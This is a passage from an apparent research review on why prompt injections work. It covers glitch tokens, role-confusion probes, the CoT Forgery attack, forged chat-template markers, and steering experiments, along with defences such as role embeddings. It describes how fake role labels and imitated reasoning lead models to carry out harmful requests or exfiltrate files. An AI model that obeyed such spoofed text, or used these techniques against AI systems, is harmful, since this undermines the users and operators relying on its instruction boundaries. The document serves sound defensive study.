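A poor embedding explains why a model fails to reproduce a token, but an attack works only if the token also disturbs how the model handles the rest of the prompt. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such disturbances in Llama 2 7B Chat. They asked the model to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, then compared its activations for the 6,425 it failed to repeat, called glitch tokens, with those for an equal number of normal tokens. Attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens but irregular for glitch tokens. MLP activations clustered tightly for normal tokens and were widely scattered for glitch tokens. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output.

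The results were similar in two other models. In Qwen 7B, the attention weights were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and above 0.8 for glitch tokens, but in Mistral 7B they centred on about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because tokens that a model can't repeat also differ from normal tokens in other ways, and are more likely to be foreign words, odd fragments or strings of punctuation. The differences in activations could partly come from these traits, and those in the late layers may only reflect the wrong answer the model is about to give.

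Zhang and colleagues also found MLP neurons that are active for more than 99 percent of normal tokens and others that are active for none. Whenever a glitch token appeared, they pushed both groups towards their normal values. Across five models, this repaired 50 percent of the glitch tokens, meaning that the model could now repeat them. Adjusting the same neurons by a fixed amount repaired 37 percent, so the specific values matter somewhat, but they did not compare these neurons with randomly chosen ones. The repair also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 45.3 to 41.7 percent.

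The number of failures in this study is surprisingly high, since Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 glitch tokens in the base version of the same model. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted a token only if the chat model failed to repeat it under three different prompts, and still found 532 among the first 2,000 tokens their search selected. They also found that models' next-token predictions are much less certain after a glitch token than after a normal one. Most of the 6,425 tokens are therefore probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. Many may be strings that the model has learned but returns in a slightly altered form, which a single exact-match test counts as a failure.

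Estimates for current models have the same problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including the recent Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.7 Flash. Each model failed at least one of three tasks on 12 to 20 percent of its vocabulary: repeating the token, spelling it or counting its characters. But a model receives a token as one unit, not as letters, so it can fail at spelling or counting even with a familiar word. The figures therefore show that token-level faults are still common, but not that a tenth of the vocabulary is under-trained. The evidence for closed models is weaker. The paper cites user posts about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 post is a bug report about an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes.

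Replacing a glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same string often repairs the error without changing the text or the model. For example, when one model received "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a single token, it described a game about building forts, but when it received the same letters as several tokens, it described the library. Across the ten models, this replacement repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens, and 82 percent of those the models had failed to repeat. Since the string stays the same, the fault must lie in how the model represents that particular token.

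Tang and colleagues chose the best replacement for each token by testing many, so the high rate does not mean that any split would work. In three of the models, undoing the last merge repaired only 38 to 44 percent. They also re-tested Zhang and colleagues' neuron adjustment, which repaired just 25 percent on these ten models.

### From the fault to the attack

There is no direct evidence that the repetition attacks in Tensor Trust were long enough to produce a sink. Attacks were limited to 500 tokens, including the attacker's command as well as the repeated block. Of the four models in which Yona and colleagues produced sinks, only LLaMa-1 needed fewer than 500 repetitions. The defender's opening instruction could take up 300 tokens, and the theorem implies that a longer prefix needs a longer run. Even if all tokens drew equal attention, a 300-token instruction would keep 37.5 percent of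 it after a run of 500. A complete loss of the prefix is therefore unlikely, but a sink in GPT-3.5 remains possible because the number of repetitions needed varies so much between models.

The position of the block also matters, because the theorem concerns the last token in the run, whereas in the game the model computes its reply after reading the attacker's command and the defender's closing instruction. Those later tokens can still attend directly to the opening instruction. A model that had begun to write random web text would also not have given the exact reply that the game required.

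A weaker version of the sink explanation could still be correct. The repeated block might form sinks that absorb some of the attention that later tokens would otherwise give to the opening instruction, leaving the attacker's command with more influence. Or the block might look like the junk that separates unrelated texts on web pages, and the model may have learned to treat what follows such junk as a new document. It is also possible that any long text would dilute the opening instruction's influence.

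An experiment on Llama 2 could separate these explanations. Toyer and colleagues tested its chat versions on their benchmarks, and Yona and colleagues located the sink neurons in the 7B base model. A researcher could compare the repeated block with varied text of the same length, then apply the repair. If the attack still works after the repair, sinks are not the cause.

Research on glitch tokens has come closer to testing an attack. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the replies and agreed with human judges 93 percent of the time. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4 percent of the requests. When the researchers replaced the glitch tokens with shorter ones that spelled the same text, the rate fell to 6.1 percent, so about 17 percentage points of the original rate depended on how the text was divided into tokens.

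That experiment tests jailbreaks and does not show which part of the model fails. The result makes it more plausible that "artisanlib" could weaken a defender's instructions, but an injection involves a conflict between two texts, and nobody has traced how a poorly trained embedding would affect its outcome. GPT-4's results give some reason for doubt, because it shares GPT-3.5's tokenizer and also mishandled many under-trained tokens, yet it resisted most of the hijacking benchmark. Toyer and colleagues suspect that it was less vulnerable to "artisanlib" in particular, though they did not test the token separately. If GPT-4 could not repeat the token but still followed the defender's instructions, that fault alone would not be enough to make the attack work.

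## Fake role tags and forged reasoning

Many human-written attacks, unlike those that use repeated characters or glitch tokens, depend on making text appear to come from someone other than its real author. An attacker might put a "User:" label in front of a command on a web page, copy the markers that open a new message, or write a paragraph that reads like the model's own reasoning. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing. They distinguish plain-text labels and separator lines from imitations of a chat template's control tokens.

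Ye and colleagues offer the fullest explanation of why these attacks work. Under their theory, called role confusion, a model infers the source of a passage mainly from its style and any source named in the text, even when the tags mark a different one. The model then gives text that imitates a trusted role the authority of that role. A rival explanation is that the model registers the correct role but fails to follow the instruction hierarchy. When earlier researchers moved instructions from one role to another, the output often stayed the same, which fits either explanation. Ye and colleagues therefore set out to measure which role a model internally assigns to each token.

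### Role probes

A probe trained on ordinary chats could not settle the question, because it might learn to detect phrases typical of reasoning, such as "The user wants". A high score on forged reasoning would then show only that the forgery reads like reasoning.

Ye and colleagues therefore used web text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained a separate probe at each layer, using the passage's tokens but not the tags.

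Position could still have distinguished the assistant copy from the others. Many reasoning models write their final answer after a finished block of reasoning, so the assistant copy would have started later in the sequence. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length inside that block and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning, or chain of thought, the token's CoTness:

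$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. A token's scores add up to 1 and there is no "no role" option, so the probe divides the probability among the roles even for untagged text.

A linear probe works only if the model represents a role along a consistent direction. In Ye and colleagues' experience, user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. It was unusually clear in gpt-oss-20b, the model they used for their main results on reasoning. Other researchers have since adapted the probes as attack detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for example, rebuilds them for Qwen and Gemma models.

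### Conversations with missing or false tags

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, and then where and when to plant them. The model reasons before each answer. With the correct tags, this reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 percent, compared with 3 percent for the user's text and 5 percent for the answers. The probe's training data contained no conversations, so these scores were a good sign that the probe had learned something general.

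They then deleted every tag. The reasoning still averaged 83 percent CoTness, although a probe that responds only to tags should not have been able to tell the passages apart. Next, they put the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags, as if someone had pasted it into a message. The reasoning scored 85 percent CoTness and only 2 percent Userness, even though the tags marked all of it as user text. The answers still scored 92 percent Assistantness.

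The probe learned only the effect of tags, so untagged text with a high score must produce a similar effect in some other way, and style is the obvious candidate. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style both activate one internal feature in the model for "this is my reasoning", and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

The experiment supports that conclusion for the directions the probe reads. Low Userness on pasted reasoning shows that style dominates this readout. Ye and colleagues go further and write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space". But the model might still record the true tag in another direction that style does not affect, and a probe trained on text whose tags and style conflict might find it.

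To see whether the result held more widely, the researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and had gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B write new replies to them. They then put each conversation inside tool tags, as if it were text from a web page. The user messages kept a Userness of 76 to 88 percent, and their Toolness was only 9 to 20 percent. If the tags determined the role, Userness would have fallen to about zero and Toolness would have risen to about 100 percent. The models' own replies were even less affected, with an Assistantness of 85 to 98 percent. The pattern was similar across layers.

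The tags had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, moving user text from user tags to tool tags lowered the text's Userness from 99.7 to 87.6 percent. The test may also exaggerate the influence of style, because the back-and-forth of the conversation around each message could also indicate who was speaking. An injected command on a web page has no such context. In 100 simulated attacks of that kind, the command averaged 51 percent Userness and 33 percent Toolness, so the model represented it as something between user text and tool text.

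All four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. In gpt-oss-20b, position in the prompt affects the Systemness score more than the system tags do, which may help explain why system prompts lose influence.

### Forged reasoning

Attackers have reason to imitate a model's reasoning, because training teaches the model to act on the conclusions it reaches there. Ye and colleagues developed an attack of this kind, called CoT Forgery, in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, which they won. For each harmful request, another model writes a paragraph in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that some policy permits the request. The attacker adds this paragraph to the user's message and sends it once, without further adjustment.

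The researchers tested this on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the average success rate was 60 percent. It was over 80 percent for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17 and 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models.

The attack also worked through tool output. An agent had to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in at most 2 percent of attempts, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent in every model tested.

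These figures describe models from 2025. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack. They suspect that these models still misidentify the source of text that looks like reasoning, but have learned to distrust such text, even when it is their own.

There is good evidence that forged reasoning does not work by persuading the model. When the forgery justified compliance with irrelevant facts, such as the user wearing a green shirt or owning a lucky coin, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible justifications. A model that assessed the forgery as a stranger's argument should have found the absurd version much weaker. However, a model might also respond to anything that sounds like a policy ruling, without representing it as its own reasoning.

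The other test was to reword each forgery in more normal language while keeping its argument. Average success across the six models fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the forged text fell from 79 to 29 percent, while its Userness rose from 3 to 63 percent. Before rewording, the forgeries had higher CoTness than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68 percent. Ye and colleagues think this is because a forgery contains more of the typical markers of reasoning than real reasoning does.

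They also changed one feature of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged text | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into normal sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Reword everything | 20% | 10% |

Clipped syntax mattered most, but replacing a single phrase also cut success by 19 percentage points. As the theory predicts, success never rose when CoTness fell. The exact rates are less certain, because Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, yet the first and last match the six-model averages, and elsewhere they report a rate of over 80 percent for that model.

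Even a leading space can affect the CoTness score. In gpt-oss-20b's chat template, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer treats "The" with and without a leading space as different tokens, and only the version without the space strongly raises CoTness.

If the theory is correct, CoTness should predict which attacks succeed. The researchers sorted all 626 attempts, with both original and reworded forgeries, into groups by the CoTness of the forged text. Attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest. CoTness depends only on the input, so it can be measured before the model writes anything.

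This result is weaker than it looks, because besides changing a text's style, rewording can make it less emphatic or change how directly it states its conclusion. Either could affect compliance without involving roles. The highest groups presumably contain mostly original forgeries and the lowest mostly reworded ones, so the rise from 9 to 90 percent may largely repeat the earlier comparison. In a replication by Mogford, a professional red-teamer, CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. Ye replied, agreeing that rewording changes many things.

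### Role declarations and other models' headers

A second experiment avoids much of this problem and gives more direct evidence about fake delimiters. Ye and colleagues used the same injected command, an order to upload a hidden file, in all 212 of their templates. They did not vary its wording because users have no uniform style that a researcher could add or remove, and because the model might recognise some versions as familiar attacks.

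Of the templates, 73 use a plain sentence or label to state where the command comes from. Another 42 use message headers from 14 other models' chat formats, and 67 are variants with changes such as different capitalization, altered spacing or missing parts. The remaining 30 contain no claim about the role. The researchers inserted the templates into web pages and measured Userness only for the command.

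Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent for Userness. The lowest-scoring templates mostly presented the command as a tool call or a tool result. Ye and colleagues report that even a plain "User:" label raises the score. Other models' headers can also raise it, although they have no official function in gpt-oss-20b. The model has evidently learned to associate such labels with user text even when they don't match the tags in its own template.

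The researchers then ran 1,000 attacks on a gpt-oss-20b agent, each with a template and one of ten Wikipedia pages chosen at random. The agent tried to upload the file in 2 percent of the attacks with the lowest Userness and 70 percent of those with the highest.

One possible objection is that templates naming the user are simply better attacks, and that Userness only identifies them. Ye and colleagues addressed this with a logistic regression that includes both the score and the declared role. With $p$ as the probability of success and $U$ as Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated:

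$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

$D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ works the same way for tools. When both are 0, the template attributes the command to the assistant. For a template that attributes it to the user, the equation predicts a success rate of 33 percent at a Userness of 0.1 and 62 percent at 0.3. Userness therefore predicts success even among templates that attribute the command to the same source.

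The declared role also has an effect of its own. At a Userness of 0.1, the predicted success rate is 17 percent for a template that names the assistant, about half the rate for one that names the user. Either Userness is an imperfect measure of the role the model assigns, or declarations also influence compliance in another way. The regression cannot show which explanation is right, or whether raising Userness would itself raise compliance. Testing the effect of raising Userness requires changing the activations directly, as later experiments have tried to do.

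### When a fake marker becomes a real token

The headers in that experiment came from other models. An attacker who copies the target model's own markers may get a stronger effect, because a genuine marker is usually a reserved token, a single unit with its own learned vector. If the same characters appear inside a web page, the tokenizer's settings determine whether the model receives the reserved token or several ordinary word fragments.

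Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, used this fact to separate the effect of the token from that of the text. They inserted a forged block into tool output. The block closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction and reopened a user turn. In one condition the markers were reserved tokens, and in another the tokenizer split them into fragments. Splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, so they also ran a control that kept the reserved tokens but split nearby ordinary words to add the same number of tokens.

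They ran 400 cases of each of two attack types from a benchmark called InjecAgent. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool that the attacker named. These are the results for instructions to take a directly harmful action:

| Model | Reserved tokens, with extra tokens added | Same text in fragments | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
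| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Without the reserved tokens, both attack types succeeded less often on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, by between 39 and 66 percentage points. Adding extra tokens alone made almost no difference. On Qwen3-8B the drop was at most 8 points, so success there depended mostly on the marker's text. Capitalising the marker's first letter, which changes its text but not its length, cut success on that model by another 39 points.

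Qwen3-8B seems to use its reasoning to recover a boundary that the tokens no longer mark. When Zhan and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it acted, the success rate of attacks with fragments fell from 75 to 36 percent, while attacks with reserved tokens became slightly more successful. The gap between the two kinds of attack widened to 50 percentage points.

An earlier study by Deng and colleagues had split the markers on the same model and found no effect. They measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which went from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result when they measured their own data the same way. In the selected cases, the attack was already almost certain to succeed, so the probability had little room to fall.

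To find out what gives a reserved token its influence, the researchers replaced only the input vector at each marker. In Llama, the average of the fragments' vectors gave a success rate of 58 percent. The vector of the nearest ordinary token gave 98 percent, the same as the original, and that of a different reserved token gave 96 percent. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, this is strong causal evidence that the forged turn's authority in Llama depends on a particular region of the embedding space and little on the exact token. The same replacements with ordinary vectors did not restore the small gap in Qwen3-8B.

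Zhan and colleagues also compared three models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In each pair, the instruction-trained version favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were reserved tokens. This makes sense if the model learns what the markers mean during that training, since they appear there only at real message boundaries.

Their explanation also led to a correct prediction about new attacks. If the markers' authority comes from their vectors, an attacker facing a tokenizer that splits the markers should look for ordinary tokens with similar vectors. The researchers searched over a hundred spellings for each model and found one whose success rate was within 2 to 12 points of the undefended rate. On three of the four models, the best spelling used an ordinary token with a similar vector.

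These results qualify the claim that style outweighs tags, but they don't contradict what Ye and colleagues measured. In the gardening test, one pair of tags enclosed a long passage whose style conflicted with them. In the forged block, a new marker came directly before the attacker's instruction. A model could respond strongly to a marker that opens a turn while style still determines how it represents the text further on. The models also differ. Qwen3 is the only family in which researchers have both probed roles and compared reserved tokens with fragments, and there the text did matter more.

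### Style and structure in newer models

Newer models seem to rely on style and structure in different proportions. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can identify roles reliably by finding the most recent reserved marker and reading the role name that follows it, which a two-layer transformer can do. But in normal training data, style and anything that resembles a header lead to the same answer, so training does little to favor the reliable method.

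One experiment tested which cues models use by placing a short phrase in a conversation and asking the model whether the message containing it was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained the text of several real messages from different roles, with no fake markers. In the other, the messages contained random web text, and fake markers suggested a false boundary. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong in the first version but failed in the second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers. A theory based on style alone would fit GPT-5.4 better than Gemini.

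Most attackers can use both cues at once. Edelman and colleagues put fake markers and a request written in a user's style into the output of a tool. The request came from the same set of harmless tasks as the real user's request, so a model had no reason to refuse it except its source. The attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

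They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, to compare each injected request with the same request from a real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7 percent of the injected requests and 28.6 percent of the genuine ones, so the source made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between them somewhat, carrying out 22.0 percent and 34.8 percent. The researchers let the attacker insert any text into the tool's output without escaping special characters, so injected requests might succeed less often in an application that filters its tool output.

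Training a model to resist misleading content does not necessarily help it resist fake markers, or vice versa. Edelman and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one for each kind of attack, and each did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. But the copy trained on fake markers was no better at resisting misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content improved slightly against a few fake markers, reaching at most 36.2 percent accuracy, and did not improve against imitations of Qwen's own format.

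Researchers showed how this can happen by training a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations in which each role had its own typical tokens. Even after the model learned the chat format, it attended mostly to nearby content and ignored the markers, so text in a user's style misled it. Further training on such attacks fixed this, but the model then attended to the nearest role name that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before it was real or fake.

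## Whether the role representation causes compliance

The link between role scores and attack success could be explained in two ways. In Ye and colleagues' account, style and role declarations change which role the model assigns to a passage, and the model complies because of that role. Alternatively, the same cues could affect the role score and compliance separately. For example, a forged paragraph might score high on CoTness because it reads like reasoning, but succeed because it sounds like a confident ruling.

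Mogford, who proposed the second explanation, compares the role probe to a thermometer, which shows who has a fever but doesn't cure them if you cool it. Under both explanations, high probe scores should accompany successful attacks. The explanations differ on what should happen when a researcher changes the model's internal role representation without changing the text.

### A replication without a verdict

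Mogford rebuilt the role probes and the forged-reasoning attack for gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card, and the main results went the same way as the originals. Mogford then steered the model on 16 harmful requests, each with an original forgery and a reworded one, by pushing its activations along the probe's direction for reasoning. A language model judged the replies. Mogford checked 20 of them by hand and agreed with the judge on all 20.

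Steering changed the CoTness score but hardly affected behaviour. The original forgeries still succeeded 75 percent of the time and the reworded ones 25 percent when both had a CoTness of about 93 percent. Steering along the direction for user text also changed CoTness without changing compliance. This seemed to be good evidence that the role representation tracks compliance but doesn't cause it.

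However, a null result means little unless the same method can change compliance at all. To test this, Mogford built a direction meant to change compliance by comparing the activations of successful and refused attacks. Pushing the reworded forgeries towards compliance should have raised their success rate, but it fell from 25 to 19 percent, or one request out of 16. Pushing the original forgeries towards refusal lowered their rate from 75 to 62 percent, or two requests. Since even this direction had so little effect, Mogford could not learn anything from the failure of the reasoning direction and withdrew the conclusion.

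Activation patching had a larger effect. The two prompts for each request are identical up to the forgery, so Mogford could copy the activations of the reworded forgery over those of the original, token by token, in layers 8, 12 and 16. The success rate fell from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much.

Mogford also tried patching only the part of the difference that the role probe reads. That part was too small to affect behaviour, so Mogford amplified it and compared it with an equally amplified change in four random dimensions. The effects were statistically indistinguishable. Any large disturbance seems to stop this jailbreak, so stopping it is a poor test of what caused it. Patching in the opposite direction, from the original forgery into the reworded one, would be a harder test, because a random disturbance is unlikely to make a model answer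 a request it would otherwise refuse.

Mogford thinks two other findings favour the thermometer. One is that about 95 percent of the difference between the activations of original and reworded forgeries lies outside the probe's role axis. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rewording changes vocabulary, sentence length and much else, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with compliance. Also, if the 95 percent refers to squared length, the other 5 percent lies in at most four of the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-20b's activations, and those four would hold only about 0.14 percent of a random difference.

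CoTness also stops predicting success among forgeries of the same style. This would seriously weaken the theory if CoTness varied widely within each style, but Ye argues that it varies too little for a noisy measurement to show the relationship. With so few requests, either Ye's explanation or a flaw in the theory is possible.

### The argument from random framing

Ye replied to the replication in the comments, under the name charlescye. Ye conceded that the probes' directions are measurements taken downstream of the model's internal role feature, and need not be the vector that drives behaviour. The team had some promising early steering results, but they were not robust. Ye claims that role confusion causes injections to succeed, whichever direction in the model carries that confusion.

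Since nobody knew how to control the role feature directly, Ye relied on an instrumental-variable argument, a method that economists use when they cannot run the experiment they want. Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises exam marks. Comparing pupils who attend with pupils who don't would be misleading, because keen pupils are more likely to attend. So the school sends invitations to a random half of its pupils. Of those with an invitation, 60 percent attend and the average mark is 74. Of the rest, 20 percent attend and the average is 70. The estimated effect of tutoring is then

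$$\frac{74 - 70}{0.6 - 0.2} = 10 \text{ marks}$$

The invitation is the instrument. The estimate is right only if the invitation affects marks solely by getting pupils to attend. If it also prompts some of them to study at home, part of the four-mark gap comes from that studying, and the estimate of 10 is too high.

In the injection experiment, the template around the command corresponds to the invitation, the role the model perceives to attendance, and compliance to the exam mark. Ye and colleagues drew the templates at random, which is sound, but it is doubtful whether a template affects compliance only through the perceived role.

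Ye argues by elimination that the role representation causes compliance. Compliance cannot cause the role reading, because the probe measures role before the model has written anything. Any rival explanation therefore needs a third factor that varies with real role tags, responds to fake declarations and affects compliance. Ye argues that any realistic factor of this kind is role identity or part of it.

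This argument overlooks other factors, such as whether the model treats a passage as a request to carry out. Real user text usually is a request, and tool output usually is not. A "User:" label can make a passage seem like a request, which plainly affects compliance. One could count this impression as part of role, but then the theory amounts to little more than the claim that models obey text they take to be a command, which is less interesting than the original claim that they are mistaken about who is speaking.

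The templates may also affect compliance more directly, without the role representation. Among the five with the lowest Userness, one puts the command inside a tool call as the text of a query, and another presents it as part of an earlier chat. A model could ignore a query or an old message without representing who wrote it. The five templates with the highest Userness all imitate the format of a user message. Helpful answers probably follow text in such formats in web data, so a model may have learned to continue with one.

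The original regression supports the same conclusion, since the declared role had an effect beyond Userness. This evidence is not strong, because the p-values were 0.025 for user declarations and 0.043 for tool declarations, and Userness is an imperfect measure of the perceived role.

For forged reasoning, where the instrument is the rewording, Ye agrees that the argument is weaker.

### A vector from tool to user

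In July 2026, another group of researchers found a vector that did change behaviour. They reused the task in which gpt-oss-20b summarises a web page containing an order to upload a secret file. They made two versions of the page, placing a user declaration before the command in one and a tool declaration in the other, both in another model's chat format. To get the vector, they averaged the activations of the command's tokens at layer 11 in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average.

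Adding this vector to attacks with a tool declaration raised their Userness, as measured by a probe three layers later. Their success rate rose steadily with steering strength, from nearly 0 to nearly 80 percent. Subtracting the vector from attacks with a user declaration lowered their success rate to nearly 0. The researchers ran 50 attacks at each strength, and 20 with a random vector, which did not have the same effect.

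The rise in attack success is much better evidence than the fall. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which develops steering as a defence against injections, shows that a single random vector can be an unreliable control. With random vectors of matched size, attack success on the data used for fitting ranged from 0 to 47.7 percent, depending on the draw. So a vector can stop attacks just by disrupting the model. But none of the matched random vectors raised attack success, so disruption is unlikely to explain a rise of almost 80 percentage points.

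It is less clear what the vector represents. It contains every average difference between a command after a user declaration and the same command after a tool declaration. The model is also more likely to obey commands that follow a user declaration, so the vector may partly encode "act on this". Such a vector could raise the Userness score as a side effect. The probe results show that steering changed the role reading, but not that this change caused the change in behaviour.

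An experiment could separate the two by building the vector from neutral text in real user and tool tags, where there is no command to obey, or by removing the component that the role probe reads and checking whether the rest of the vector still works. Russinovich comes close to the first test. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along a user-versus-tool axis from a role probe alone changed attack success. Together with the July experiment, this makes a good case that something close to the perceived role affects compliance with agent injections in that model.

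The case does not extend to forged reasoning. The July method captures the difference a declared role makes, but style has more influence than the declared role on whether gpt-oss-20b represents text as its own reasoning. The researchers therefore expected a reasoning vector built from tags to have little effect, and did not try one. A vector built from original and reworded forgeries would include everything else that rewording changes, and nobody has yet found a vector that isolates reasoning.

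The discussion under *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the blog post that presents the role confusion theory, provides some indirect evidence. The team added a system prompt warning models to look out for spoofed reasoning and repeated the attack on another set of harmful requests. The attack's success rate stayed at 96 percent for gpt-oss-20b, and fell from 97 to 92 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 88 to 83 percent for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning and still failed to notice the forgery. The team's interpretation is that the models failed to recognize the forgery, not that they disregarded the warning. That seems plausible, but a model could also overlook a forgery it never mistook for its own thoughts, because it is bad at judging what counts as suspicious.

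### Different results in other models

Mogford's replication, the July experiment and the original tests of whether role scores predict attack success all used gpt-oss-20b, but the result appears to depend on the model. When Russinovich steered Qwen3-30B along its user-versus-tool axis, attack success did not change. Steering at the same strength along a different direction, built by comparing injections the model followed with ones it resisted, reduced attack success sharply.

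The role scores differed between the two models in the same way. Successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers that Russinovich examined, but Userness did not predict success in Qwen3-30B.

Qwen3-30B is nonetheless vulnerable to attacks that imitate roles. Russinovich replayed emails that had succeeded in the LLMail-Inject competition against both models. Fake conversation turns and forged tool calls accounted for at least 90 percent of the attacks that still worked. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 replayed attacks succeeded, and steering with the follow-versus-resist direction stopped all of them without using the role axis. An attack can evidently work by faking a role even when the measured role direction has no detectable effect on compliance. The test covered only one axis, so Qwen3-30B might still represent the role along another direction.

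Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap in smaller models. They built a direction by comparing commands the user wanted carried out with the same commands in text the user wanted summarised, so "role" here means instruction or data, not the identity of the speaker. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction distinguished hijacked agent runs from runs in which the model resisted, with an AUROC of up to 0.835.

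Editing the activations along the same direction had almost no effect on attacks in a simulated Slack workspace:

| Direction used for the edit | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| No edit | 32.5% |
| Random | 32.1% |
| Instruction versus data | 31.6% |
| Hijacked versus resisted runs in Slack | 19.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Success stayed near 34.6 percent with the instruction-versus-data direction and fell to 21.2 percent with the direction from Slack. This is what we would expect if the instruction-versus-data direction tracks the outcome but does not control it.

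But the directions in this work generally transferred badly. One that Yu and colleagues built from synthetic tool outputs cut attack success on similar outputs from 85.2 to 15.4 percent but had little effect in Slack. The instruction-versus-data direction may have failed because simple prompts differ too much from agent tasks, rather than because the distinction is irrelevant to compliance.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that the instruction-versus-data direction can also carry information about which tool a request calls for. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and patched only the component along that direction from one request into the other. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases. Patching everything except that component switched it in only 4 to 7 percent.

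This is weaker evidence that role controls action than it first appears, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions and so had the same role. By those layers, the direction must also have carried information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues therefore say that the experiment tests sensitivity to the direction and does not isolate role. The same doubt applies to the July vector.

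### Models with a built-in role signal

Another way to test the theory is to give a model a role signal that attackers cannot forge. The software that assembles a prompt can track where each piece came from. Besides placing tags at the boundaries, it can mark every token between them by changing the token's input vector. If injections succeed because models misidentify roles, marking the tokens should make injections less effective.

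Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with instructional segment embeddings, which add a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for each kind of source. According to results quoted in a comment on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, average robust accuracy rose by up to 15.75 percent on the Structured Query benchmark and up to 18.68 percent on the Instruction Hierarchy benchmark. The models also became slightly better at following ordinary instructions, so the added robustness did not come from ignoring instructions in general.

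*ASIDE* (2025) describes a method that rotates the embeddings instead. Whoever deploys the model labels each piece of input as instruction or data. An email service, for example, would label the emails as data. The model leaves instruction embeddings as they are and rotates data embeddings by a fixed angle. For a pair of coordinates, the rotation is

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$$

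Rotating (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. The same word therefore has two vectors that look unrelated, depending on whether it appears as an instruction or as data. Rotating by 180 degrees gives (−3, −1), which points the opposite way along the same line.

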